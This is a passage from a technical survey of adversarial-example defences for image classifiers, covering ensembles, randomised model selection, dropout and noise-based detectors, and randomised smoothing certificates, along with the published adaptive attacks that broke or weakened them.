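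Both uses depend on the models making different mistakes. Suppose an attack fools each of five models 20% of the time, and the models it fools all give the same wrong label. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 5.8\%$$

If the same images fool all five models, the majority vote is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single model. The table also includes an intermediate case, where 10% of the attacks fool every model and the models' remaining errors are independent of each other.

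| Overlap between the models' errors | Wrong majority | All five agree on the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Half of each model's errors | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Complete | 20% | 20% |

A system that raises an alarm unless all the models agree misses only the attacks in the last column. These are about 1 attack in 3,000 if the models' errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if the models share half of their errors. Shared errors therefore affect the alarm much more than they affect the vote.

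Requiring unanimity also causes false alarms. If each of the five models independently mislabels 5% of clean images, at least one will be wrong on 22.6% of clean images, and the system will reject almost all of those. The defender wants models that make the same mistakes on clean images but not on adversarial ones, which is hard to achieve.

### Why one change can fool several models

Transfer makes errors overlap even when the attacker targets only one model, because similar networks tend to rely on the same fragile features.

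An attacker who knows the ensemble doesn't need to rely on transfer. The attacker can look for a single image that fools all $k$ models by adding up their objectives:

$$\min_{D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_j(x')$$

As before, $L_j$ is low when model $j$ gives a wrong label. Each model's 20% failure rate in the example is no longer fixed, because the attacker is now searching for inputs where the models' failures overlap.

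A simplified case shows roughly how much protection extra models can offer. Suppose each model is linear near the image, and an L2 change of length $r$ in that model's weakest direction is just enough to fool it. If the weakest directions of the $k$ models are all at right angles, the shortest change that fools every model has length $r\sqrt{k}$. With five such models, the attacker would need a change only 2.24 times as large as for one model, while the defender would need five times as much computation. If the weakest directions are similar, the attacker needs almost no increase in the size of the change.

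The defender gains more if the models' weak directions point in opposing directions. For two linear models whose weak directions are at an angle $\theta$, the shortest change that fools both has length $r\sqrt{2/(1+\cos\theta)}$. This is $1.41r$ at 90° and $2r$ at 120°, and grows without limit as the angle approaches 180°. Real networks are not linear, so an attacker may find a shorter change. Several attempts to train models that differ are still based on this reasoning.

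Ordinary training doesn't make the models differ enough. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained ten CIFAR-10 networks of the same design and attacked them jointly. The ensemble was more robust than a single network at every attack budget they tried, but at 8/255 its accuracy was about 0%, whether it used the mean or the median of the networks' logits.

### Adding weak defences together

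*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one in three systems, using attacks designed for each.

Xu, Evans and Qi's feature squeezing compares a single classifier's predictions on three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colours, and one smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The suspicion score is the largest L1 distance between any two of the three sets of probabilities. For example, if the classifier gives the original 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and the smoothed version 20% and 80%, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The threshold that worked best on MNIST was about 0.31, so moving 16 percentage points from one class to another is enough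 to flag an image.

The detector was 99.74% accurate against two fixed attacks, on a test set that was half clean and half adversarial. He and colleagues then looked for adversarial images that the classifier mislabelled in the same way with and without squeezing, and found one for every original image they tried. The table gives the average L2 change, including for attacks on each type of squeezing separately.

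| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Feature squeezing, comparing all three versions | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the successful adversarial images had an average suspicion score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for clean images. An image that gets past the full detector will nearly always also fool the classifier after its colours are reduced. A change of 0.601 is enough to get past the full detector, so the 0.945 reported for colour reduction alone can't really be the smallest change that works. The attack on colour reduction alone must have missed smaller changes, probably because rounding the colours removes the gradient.

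He et al. describe the changes as small throughout. That is fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for MNIST, where 4.76 is well above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice something wrong with a digit. Feature squeezing did make MNIST harder to attack, mostly because a digit remains recognizable when reduced to pure black and white.

In the specialist ensemble proposed by Abbasi and Gagné, each class has one specialist trained only on the classes that attacks most often confuse with it, and another trained on the remaining classes. For ten digits, this makes 20 specialists, and a generalist trained on every class brings the total to 21 classifiers. An adversarial example should split the vote, and the system treats a split vote as low confidence.

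Again, an adaptive attack succeeded on every MNIST image, making the generalist and every specialist that covered the target class vote for it. The average change was 2.50, or 81% more than for an undefended classifier. Some of that increase may not come from the ensemble, since the attack aimed at randomly chosen labels and the baseline appears to come from attacks that accepted any wrong label. The specialists helped least when the target was a class that attacks often confuse with the true one, although they should have helped most in those cases. The average change there was only 1.86.

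For the last system, He and colleagues combined three detectors described earlier: Gong's network on pixels, Metzen's network on activations and Feinman's density score. The system rejected an image if any of the three did. On CIFAR-10, combining them raised the change needed for a successful attack from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still invisible.

Transfer between the detectors explains some of the weakness. Images made to get past Gong's network also got past the density score 96% of the time, and those made to get past Metzen's network did so 92% of the time. Adding the density score to either network would therefore stop very few of these images. Images made to get past the density score fooled the two networks much less often (21% and 18%), but an attacker doesn't need to rely on transfer because they can target all three detectors at once.

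Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, argue for using many more defences and making them more varied. They trained 72 classifiers for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, each on images altered in a different way, such as by rotating, shifting or compressing them. Against fixed attacks, the error rate generally fell as they added classifiers, and varied alterations usually worked better than many versions of one. Against a fully informed attacker, they tested only FGSM, the weakest of the standard attacks, and even then the error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than for an undefended model, with no improvement at the weakest setting. They also point out that attacking the ensemble took five times as long, which would hardly stop a determined attacker.

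### Training models to differ

Several methods train the members of an ensemble together and reward them for differing from one another. The methods vary a good deal in which differences they reward.

ADP, which Tianyu Pang and colleagues published in 2019, lets the members agree on the right answer but rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong ones. For each member, it removes the probability of the correct class, scales the remaining probabilities to unit length, and treats them as a vector. The training objective rewards these vectors for spanning a large volume. With two members, the volume is the area of the parallelogram the vectors span. For a cat picture, the area is 1 if one member gives all its leftover probability to "dog" and the other gives it all to "truck", and 0 if both give it all to "dog". ADP is meant to keep an attack that pushes one member towards "dog" from pushing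 the other the same way.

The ADP paper reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the paper's attacks were too weak because its results at 0.02 were slightly better than those of an adversarially trained model, which seemed unlikely. The main attacks ran for only 10 steps. Letting one run until it stopped improving reduced accuracy to 10%, and repeating that attack and adding a different kind reduced accuracy to 0%.

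EMPIR combines three networks that differ in numerical precision and takes a majority vote. One is an ordinary network, while the other two store their activations in 2 bits and their weights in 4 or 2 bits. Tramèr and colleagues reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Their attack objective averaged the three networks' probabilities, although they had expected to need one better suited to a vote.

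A third defence in the same study borrows from error-correcting codes. Each member learns to answer a yes-or-no question that divides the classes into two groups, so each class has its own pattern of answers. The system picks the class whose pattern is closest to the members' answers. If the patterns are different enough, a few wrong answers don't change the result. The reported accuracy was 57% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to under 5%. The defence was masking its gradients through numerically unstable calculations. The original paper had also reported an accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which was a clear warning sign, because that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey square, and no ten-class system can then do better than about 10%.

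In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) revisited ensembles based on error-correcting output codes, changing the design and adding a form of adversarial training. They report that these ensembles resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary ones, but that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable.

Other methods act on the causes of transfer more directly. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, describe three of them. GAL pushes the members' gradients apart, as the two-model calculation above would suggest. DVERGE trains the members to rely on different fragile features. TRS adds a requirement that the models be smooth, because its developers showed that different gradients alone don't guarantee low transfer. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings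 of an image, and in a sharply curved model it says little about what happens at the edge of the budget. (Dbouk and Shanbhag list GAL among the methods broken in 2020, but it wasn't one of the thirteen defences in that study.)

DVERGE reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. Each of three DVERGE networks kept an accuracy of about 87% on examples made for the others, although it failed completely on those made for itself. This low transfer was a poor guide to what a single perturbation aimed at all three could do, even though it made their errors look nearly independent.

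### Choosing one model at random

Running five models on every input takes five times as much computation as running one. A randomised ensemble avoids the extra computation by choosing one member at random for each input and returning its label. It can't flag a perturbed input, since it has no other labels to compare, but the attacker doesn't know which member it will choose.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, justify this with game theory. Suppose one change to an image fools model A, another fools model B, and no change within the budget fools both. An attacker who knows the system can always fool it if it uses only A or only B. If the system instead picks between them with equal probability for each image, any one change fails at least half the time. Pinot and colleagues prove that for every deterministic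 classifier, some random mixture does better in the worst case, provided the attacker incurs some small penalty for making changes.

Their practical version mixes an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on adversarial examples made to attack the first. On CIFAR-10, they report 55% accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Under the C&W attack, the figures were 53% and 35%.

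Dbouk and Shanbhag found a basic flaw in the standard attack on these systems. The attack follows the gradient of the members' average loss, but the best direction against the average may work badly against every member. For example, take an image with two pixels and an L2 limit of 1 on the perturbation. Changing the first pixel by 0.8 fools model A, and changing the second by 0.8 fools model B. Making both changes would exceed the limit, because their combined length is 1.13. The attack on the average treats the two pixels equally and changes each by 0.71, which fools neither model. A researcher using this attack would therefore measure 100% accuracy, even though changing either pixel alone by 0.8 would fool the system half the time.

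Averaging over random choices is the right way to attack many randomised defences, such as random image resizing. But the attacker here wants to fool as many ensemble members as possible, and the average loss measures that poorly. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, deals with the members individually and checks how many of them a change fools. The table compares the two attacks on pairs of networks trained with Pinot and colleagues' method.

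| Dataset and L∞ budget | One adversarially trained model | Random pair, standard attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The apparent gain of 11 to 15 points became a loss on all four datasets. The single models in the table faced only the standard attack, which may have put the pairs at a disadvantage. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of choosing each network and measured the result with ARC, and using the first network every time always worked best. The standard test had also given a warning sign, because ten random restarts, which should make the attack stronger, raised the pair's accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%.

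The three DVERGE networks did even worse. When one was chosen at random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 43.4% under the standard attack and 14.9% under ARC. If each change could fool only one of the three networks, accuracy could not have fallen below about 67%. So for most images, some change fooled at least two networks, even though changes made for one network rarely transferred to another.

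A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two models helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the models' robust risks, and let $p$ be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both. A random choice beats the better model if and only if

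$$p > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

The defender's best strategy is then to choose between the two models with a fair coin, which gives a risk of $(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p)/2$. If the two models' risks are 50% and 56% and $p$ is 20%, the coin toss reduces the risk to 43%. If $p$ is only 4%, the defender should use the better model every time. In practice, $p$ stays low because adversarial examples transfer between models.

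This result casts doubt on the original 55% without any new attack. An attacker can always fool the second network in Pinot and colleagues' mixture, so $\eta_2$ is 100%. And $p$ can't be larger than $\eta_1$, because it counts only images on which the first network is vulnerable. If a coin toss picks the network, the risk is therefore at least $(\eta_1 + 1 - \eta_1)/2$, or 50%. Since the first network had a robust accuracy of 42%, no choice of odds could have raised the mixture's above 50%.

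For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the risk can't fall below the smallest value of $\eta_k/k$, where $\eta_k$ is the risk of the $k$-th most robust model. Four models with a risk of 50% each could reach 12.5%, but only if no change fooled two of them. Choosing a model at random is also never worse than using the worst member, a guarantee that doesn't hold for averaging the members' logits.

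These results led to a training method called BARRE, which trains each new network on attacks against the whole random ensemble, including that network. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ARC rose from 48.7% for one network to 52.1%. Each query still takes the same compute as running one network, though the defender has to train and store four. Most of the gain is possible without BARRE, since four networks adversarially trained separately and chosen at random reached 51.4%.

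These figures are for an attacker who gets one attempt per image. If an image fools half of the members and the attacker can submit it three times, the attacker has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence combines nearly all of these ideas. It uses several resolutions of each image, takes predictions from many layers of a network and combines them in a vote meant to resist manipulation.

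The system turns each 32 by 32 CIFAR image into four versions that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise, small random shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour to each, then scales them all to the same size. The network receives the four versions stacked as one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3. The inspiration was the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

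The second idea came from an experiment on a ResNet-152 network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple classifier to every layer, then attacked the network's final output. The last few layers gave the attacker's label, but most of the earlier ones still gave the original class. Attacks on early or middle layers also had little effect elsewhere in the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that this disagreement could be used to detect altered images. They chose instead to combine the layers' predictions by voting, a task they describe as strictly harder than detection.

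An average of the logits would be easy to manipulate, because one very confident member can outweigh the others. Suppose four members each score "dog" 3 and "cat" 0, and the attacker makes a fifth score "dog" 0 and "cat" 15. The averages are 2.4 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", so "cat" wins with one vote out of five. The system's voting rule, called CrossMax, takes three steps:

1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class gets 0.
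2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. Give each class the median of its remaining scores, or the third highest when the members are layers of one network.

In the example, the first step changes the four ordinary members' scores to 0 for "dog" and −3 for "cat", and the fifth member's to −15 and 0. The second step changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −3 for "cat", so "dog" wins. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to a Vickrey auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and gains nothing by exaggerating.

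They tested the system with the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised models. Without adversarial training, the strongest version, a CrossMax vote among three complete systems, scored 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The best entries on the public leaderboard at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the results to 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four points, too small to explain results this high.

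When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered an image to make the system assign it to a particular class, the changes often looked like that class to people, as also happens with many adversarially trained models. This suggested that the gradients were useful and the attacks were working properly, which was another reason to take the defence seriously.

A re-evaluation in late 2024 reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the accuracy to nearly zero. That result was wrong because of the error described earlier, in which each round of the attack measured its change from the previous round's output. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports that the perturbation was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. The default of 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255. One published example shows a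 change of 83/255, which is easily visible.

Fort found the problem after a separate implementation of the attack, with strict checks on the budget, failed to reproduce the results. Jie Zhang, the re-evaluation's first author, confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later.

The corrected version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* appeared in 2025, with results from a second group that had been testing the defence independently. On CIFAR-10, the publicly released version of the defence kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 10.9% under properly bounded adaptive attacks. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-100 were 47.9% and 13.6%. The correction did not change the original conclusion that the defence's robustness was greatly overstated.

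The voting rule, CrossMax, had been hiding the gradient. When the researchers made adversarial examples on a copy of the system that used a plain average instead, then tried them on the real system, CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped from 54.0% to 32.6%. The random noise also hid the gradient, and averaging over it helped lower accuracy further. An existing test by Zimmermann and colleagues would have revealed the problem. It plants adversarial examples that a sound attack should find, and the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

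Fort maintains that the defence has some real robustness. A stronger version, using all 54 layers of ResNet-152, had an accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under bounded adaptive attacks. The re-evaluation didn't cover that version, so the figures don't conflict, but the result is preliminary and comes from the defence's developer.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count, because the altered images look like something else. At a lecture, most of the audience agreed with the system that an altered picture of a house showed a road and an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. If a change of 8/255 can do this to a tiny, blurry picture, it is wrong to assume, as is usual, that the original label still applies to that picture. The evidence is thin, because it consists of two images and the audience chose from a short list of classes. In the re-evaluation's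 examples, some changes resemble the target class and others don't.

### Ensembles of adversarially trained models

The most robust ensembles so far consist of models trained on strong attacks. It is hard to tell how much of their robustness comes from having several models and how much from the training or the extra size.

In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) separated these effects on CIFAR-10. They compared two adversarially trained networks with one network about as large as the two combined. They also compared training the pair separately with training it as a single system, with attacks aimed at the average of the two networks' predictions. The table gives the accuracy after 500 steps of PGD at 8/255.

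| System | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One network | 44% |
| One network of twice the size | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks trained as one system | 52% |

Without adversarial training, a pair of networks scored 2%, so voting alone did not help. Two networks trained separately did no better than one large network. Training the two together as one system added five points at equal size.

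The way they achieved this makes such networks unsuitable for detecting attacks. In a version with four networks, the ensemble labelled 87.6% of clean images correctly, while the individual networks labelled between 49% and 79% correctly. The weakest network must therefore have disagreed with the ensemble on at least 38% of clean images. The four networks had become parts of one larger classifier, so disagreement between them did not indicate an attack.

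Later evidence that ensembles do better with equal resources is weaker. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested MRBoost, which trains networks one after another so that each makes up for the weaknesses of those before it. On CIFAR-10, four ResNet-18 networks together reached 52.2%, compared with 48.7% for one, but used four times the computation per image. Their comparison across network sizes indicates that a larger, adversarially trained single network can be as robust for the same computation. The 2018 comparison included only one larger network, a widened version of the original, and a better design might have closed the gap. BARRE nearly matches MRBoost's accuracy while running one network per query, so it has an advantage over a single network only if the extra memory and training matter little.

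Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, published in November 2026, is in effect a two-member ensemble. It flags an input when the second network's output casts doubt on the first network's label. Its robust accuracy is roughly 38%, far below the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10 in 2025 with a single network.

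## Whether asking the same model repeatedly helps

A defender who can't get several models to make different mistakes can instead run one model on the same image many times. A deterministic classifier gives the same output every time, so the defender has to vary either the model, for example by switching parts of it off at random, or the image, for example by adding noise.

Querying a model repeatedly with randomly changed copies of an image could help detect attacks if the changes rarely affect the label of a clean image but often undo an attacker's carefully chosen perturbation. Crawford and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the changes undo perturbations often enough, since ordinary adversarial examples made with a large budget nearly always survived random rotations, crops and colour changes.

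### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's activations each time an image passes through. Engineers normally turn it off once training is over. Feinman and colleagues, who also proposed the density score described earlier, left it on and measured how much the probabilities varied from run to run. If $F_{r_i}(x)$ is the list of probabilities from run $i$, the uncertainty over $L$ runs is

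$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert F_{r_i}(x)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} F_{r_i}(x)\Big\rVert_2^2$$

This equals the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. Suppose there are two classes, and the probability of "cat" is 90% in half the runs and 70% in the other half. The first term is 0.70, the second is 0.68, and the uncertainty is 0.02. A classifier that gives "cat" 60% in every run has an uncertainty of 0, although its confidence is lower.

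Carlini and Wagner tested this detector with 30 runs per image, after finding that using more than 20 made little difference. With a threshold of 0.02, it detected 96% of the examples from two weak attacks on MNIST and rejected fewer than 1% of clean images. It detected 75% of examples from the C&W attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Their first adaptive attack treated the classifier and the detector as one classifier with an extra class, as they had done for several other detectors. Dropout still caught 60% of the examples. The uncertainty depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, while logits vary much less, so no single weight could balance misleading the classifier against keeping the uncertainty low. They then left the uncertainty out of the objective and looked for images that many random versions of the network would give the same wrong label. The uncertainty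 is low when nearly every version gives the same label, even a wrong one. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Against dropout on CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average L2 change of 1.1, about five times as large as for an undefended network, but people still couldn't see it. On MNIST, the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to visible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". They reasoned that fooling many random versions of a network is much like fooling a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial example that transfers to another network needs a change about four times as large as one that doesn't, so dropout removed most of the attacker's advantage from knowing the model.

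The factor of five is less impressive than it sounds because the starting point was so small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 1.1 moves each value by about 5/255, which is less than the usual budget of 8/255. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner thought randomness was the most promising direction for future work. They thought it might allow detection if someone found a way to eliminate transfer, but nobody has found one.

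### Adding noise and watching the logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, kept the model fixed and added random noise to the image. They found that the noise moved the logits of an adversarial example back towards the true class, but usually not far enough to restore the right label. A detector that checked only for label changes would miss most attacks, so they measured the change in the logits.

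Let $y$ be the label the classifier gives to $x$, and let $i$ be any other class. The detector averages, over random noise $\eta$,

$$\big[Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_y\big] - \big[Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y\big]$$

which is how far noise helps class $i$ catch up with class $y$. Suppose an image has logits of 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", and noise changes the averages to 6.5 and 6. Class "dog" was 3 behind and is now 0.5 behind, so it has gained 2.5. If noise helps "dog" gain 0.5 on average for clean images labelled "cat", with a standard deviation of 0.5, this gain is 4 standard deviations above normal. The detector rejects the image if any class gains too much, and that class is also its best guess at the true label.

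Against PGD, the test caught 99.1% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 0.2% of clean images, and results on ImageNet were similar. Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averaged the usual attack objective over 100 noisy copies. The test still caught 71.4% of adversarial examples while rejecting 4.5% of clean images. Roth and colleagues concluded that an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

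Tramèr and colleagues explained why that attack had failed. In the example, the gain of 2.5 is the label's original lead of 3 minus its lead of 0.5 under noise. PGD makes the original lead abnormally large because its objective rewards a larger lead. C&W leaves the top two classes nearly tied, so noise easily changes which one ranks first. Averaging over noise makes the wrong label steadier but doesn't stop the original lead from being too large. A successful attack has to make both leads look ordinary.

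The simplest way to do that is to give the image the logits of a clean image from another class, as Sabour and colleagues had done with activations. The noise test caught only 17% of these images. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because the defender has to loosen the thresholds to keep the extra checks from causing more false alarms. When the attack also matched the logits under noise, the detector caught none.

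*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) reached the same result independently. Its attack imitated the average logits of clean images in the target class, with and without noise. The paper also replaced Roth's fixed rule with a small network trained to recognise unusual logits. The table shows the share of adversarial examples caught on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with one level of noise, when the detectors rejected 5% of clean images.

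| Detector | C&W objective | C&W objective averaged over noise | Imitating clean logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth's test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Network trained on the logits | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

Rejecting 5% of all images at random would have caught more of the imitations than either detector did. Training the network on imitations raised its detection rate to 62.7%, but an attack aimed at the new version cut it to 1.7%. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the rate was 2.9%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits can't reveal adversarial examples at all, but tests on one undefended classifier can't establish that. Tramèr and colleagues point out that giving an image another class's logits is hard when the classifier is adversarially trained, and they leave open how well the noise test would work in that case.

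### How easily the label changes

Another kind of test attacks the received image and measures how hard it is to change the label. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, argue that most attacks stop just after crossing the boundary between two labels, so the label of an adversarial example should be easy to change back. On CIFAR-10, they estimated that the smallest change needed to alter an image's label averaged 0.385 for clean images, 0.274 for FGSM examples and 0.0005 for C&W examples. That estimate took up to about 1,150 seconds per image, so their detector instead measures how long a standard attack takes to succeed and rejects the image if the attack succeeds too quickly.

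Roth and colleagues had found the opposite for PGD examples, which were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, while clean images were 0.27 away. Both findings can be right, because the attacks stop at different points. An adversarial example's distance from the boundary therefore depends on where the attack stopped, which the attacker can choose.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) proposed a detector with two tests. It rejects an image if noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, which should catch adversarial examples near a boundary, or if a fresh attack needs too many steps to change the label, which should catch those far from one. The defence relied on the assumption that no adversarial example would pass both tests. Tramèr and colleagues found some that did by searching the line between a clean image and a confidently mislabelled version of it, where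 some points were steady under noise but still close enough to a boundary. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks. They also found that the attack used by the detector took steps of very uneven size, which made the number of steps a poor measure of distance. Correcting this would probably have made the defence somewhat stronger.

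Zhao and colleagues report that their detector, combined with adversarial training and a second detector for large changes, reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 0%. This is hard to believe, because an attack that succeeds 72% of the time against an adversarially trained network uses a large perturbation budget. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector that stops every such attack would imply a nearly perfect classifier at half that budget.

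These tests need many runs per image. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2021) instead used a single random change to at most three pixels. It compared the direction in which an attack would push the image's activations before and after the change, and also compared it with the direction for a similar clean image of the predicted class. These directions mostly agreed for clean images. The detector's average AUC over five standard attacks was 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet. Against such attacks, one well-chosen measurement can evidently replace hundreds of noisy runs, but Roth's test had also done this well before attackers imitated clean logits.

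### Voting over noisy copies

The noise tests try to recognise an attack. Randomised smoothing uses noise to make the label itself more stable, and it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a new classifier, $g$, which returns the label that the original classifier, $f$, is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the image:

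$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is independent for every value in the image and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

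can alter the label that $g$ returns. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability $p$. It is 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The proof asks how badly things could go for any classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst case is a classifier with a single flat boundary at right angles to the move, placed so that exactly 10% of the original cloud is on the wrong side. After the move, the share of copies labelled "cat" is

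$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

A move of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes for "cat". At 0.64 the worst case is an even split, and beyond that "cat" could lose. Nobody can improve the formula using only the vote shares, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just past $R$.

The result requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks far too large for most other certification methods. It works because the noise is much larger than the perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical L2 length of about 28, compared with a certified radius of 0.64. The network has to classify very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added the same noise during training. Accuracy falls as the noise increases. The table gives their best ImageNet results at each radius.

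| L2 radius | Noise, $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small for large images. A change of 8/255 to every value of an ImageNet picture has an L2 length of about 12. A radius of 0.5 allows only about 0.3/255 per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

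### More queries cannot correct a wrong majority

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it by running noisy copies and counting the votes. The estimate contains sampling error, which shrinks as the number of queries grows. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of votes in $n$ independent queries and $p$ is the true share, Hoeffding's inequality gives

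$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{p} - p| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting $t = 0.05$ and the right-hand side to 5% gives $n = 738$, so about 740 queries are enough to estimate a vote share within 5 points at 95% confidence, whatever the true share is. (The usual normal approximation gives about 385.) By the same inequality, getting within 1 point takes about 18,400 queries.

Sampling error matters most when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues' system declines to answer if the leading label isn't clearly ahead. On ImageNet, it declined for 12% of images when it voted over 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker could create near ties to make the system decline to answer, without ever causing a wrong label.

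Taking a majority vote over repeated queries makes the answer more likely to be the label the model gives most often, so no number of queries helps if that label is wrong. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the network labels 60% of its noisy copies "dog". A single query gives the wrong label 60% of the time, a majority of 11 queries gives it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 gives it 98% of the time. If the network instead labelled 60% of the copies correctly, the same majority votes would be right 75% and 98% of the time.

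An attacker who averages over the defender's randomness is trying to produce this kind of wrong majority, as the attack on dropout and the attacks on the noise test did. Increasing the number of runs from 30 to 3,000 lets the defender measure the score more precisely, but the attacker has already made that score look normal.

### Certificates for images that may already be perturbed

A certificate applies to the image the defender received, which may not be the clean one. Suppose the system labels an image "dog" with a certified radius of 0.64. If an attacker made that image by changing a clean one by less than 0.64, the clean image is also inside the radius, so the system would have labelled it "dog" too. The certificate doesn't establish that the image is unaltered, and the label "dog" may still be wrong. The classifier may have mislabelled the clean image, or an attacker able to make larger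 changes could have started with an image of a cat and moved it far enough into the "dog" region to get a certificate for the wrong label.

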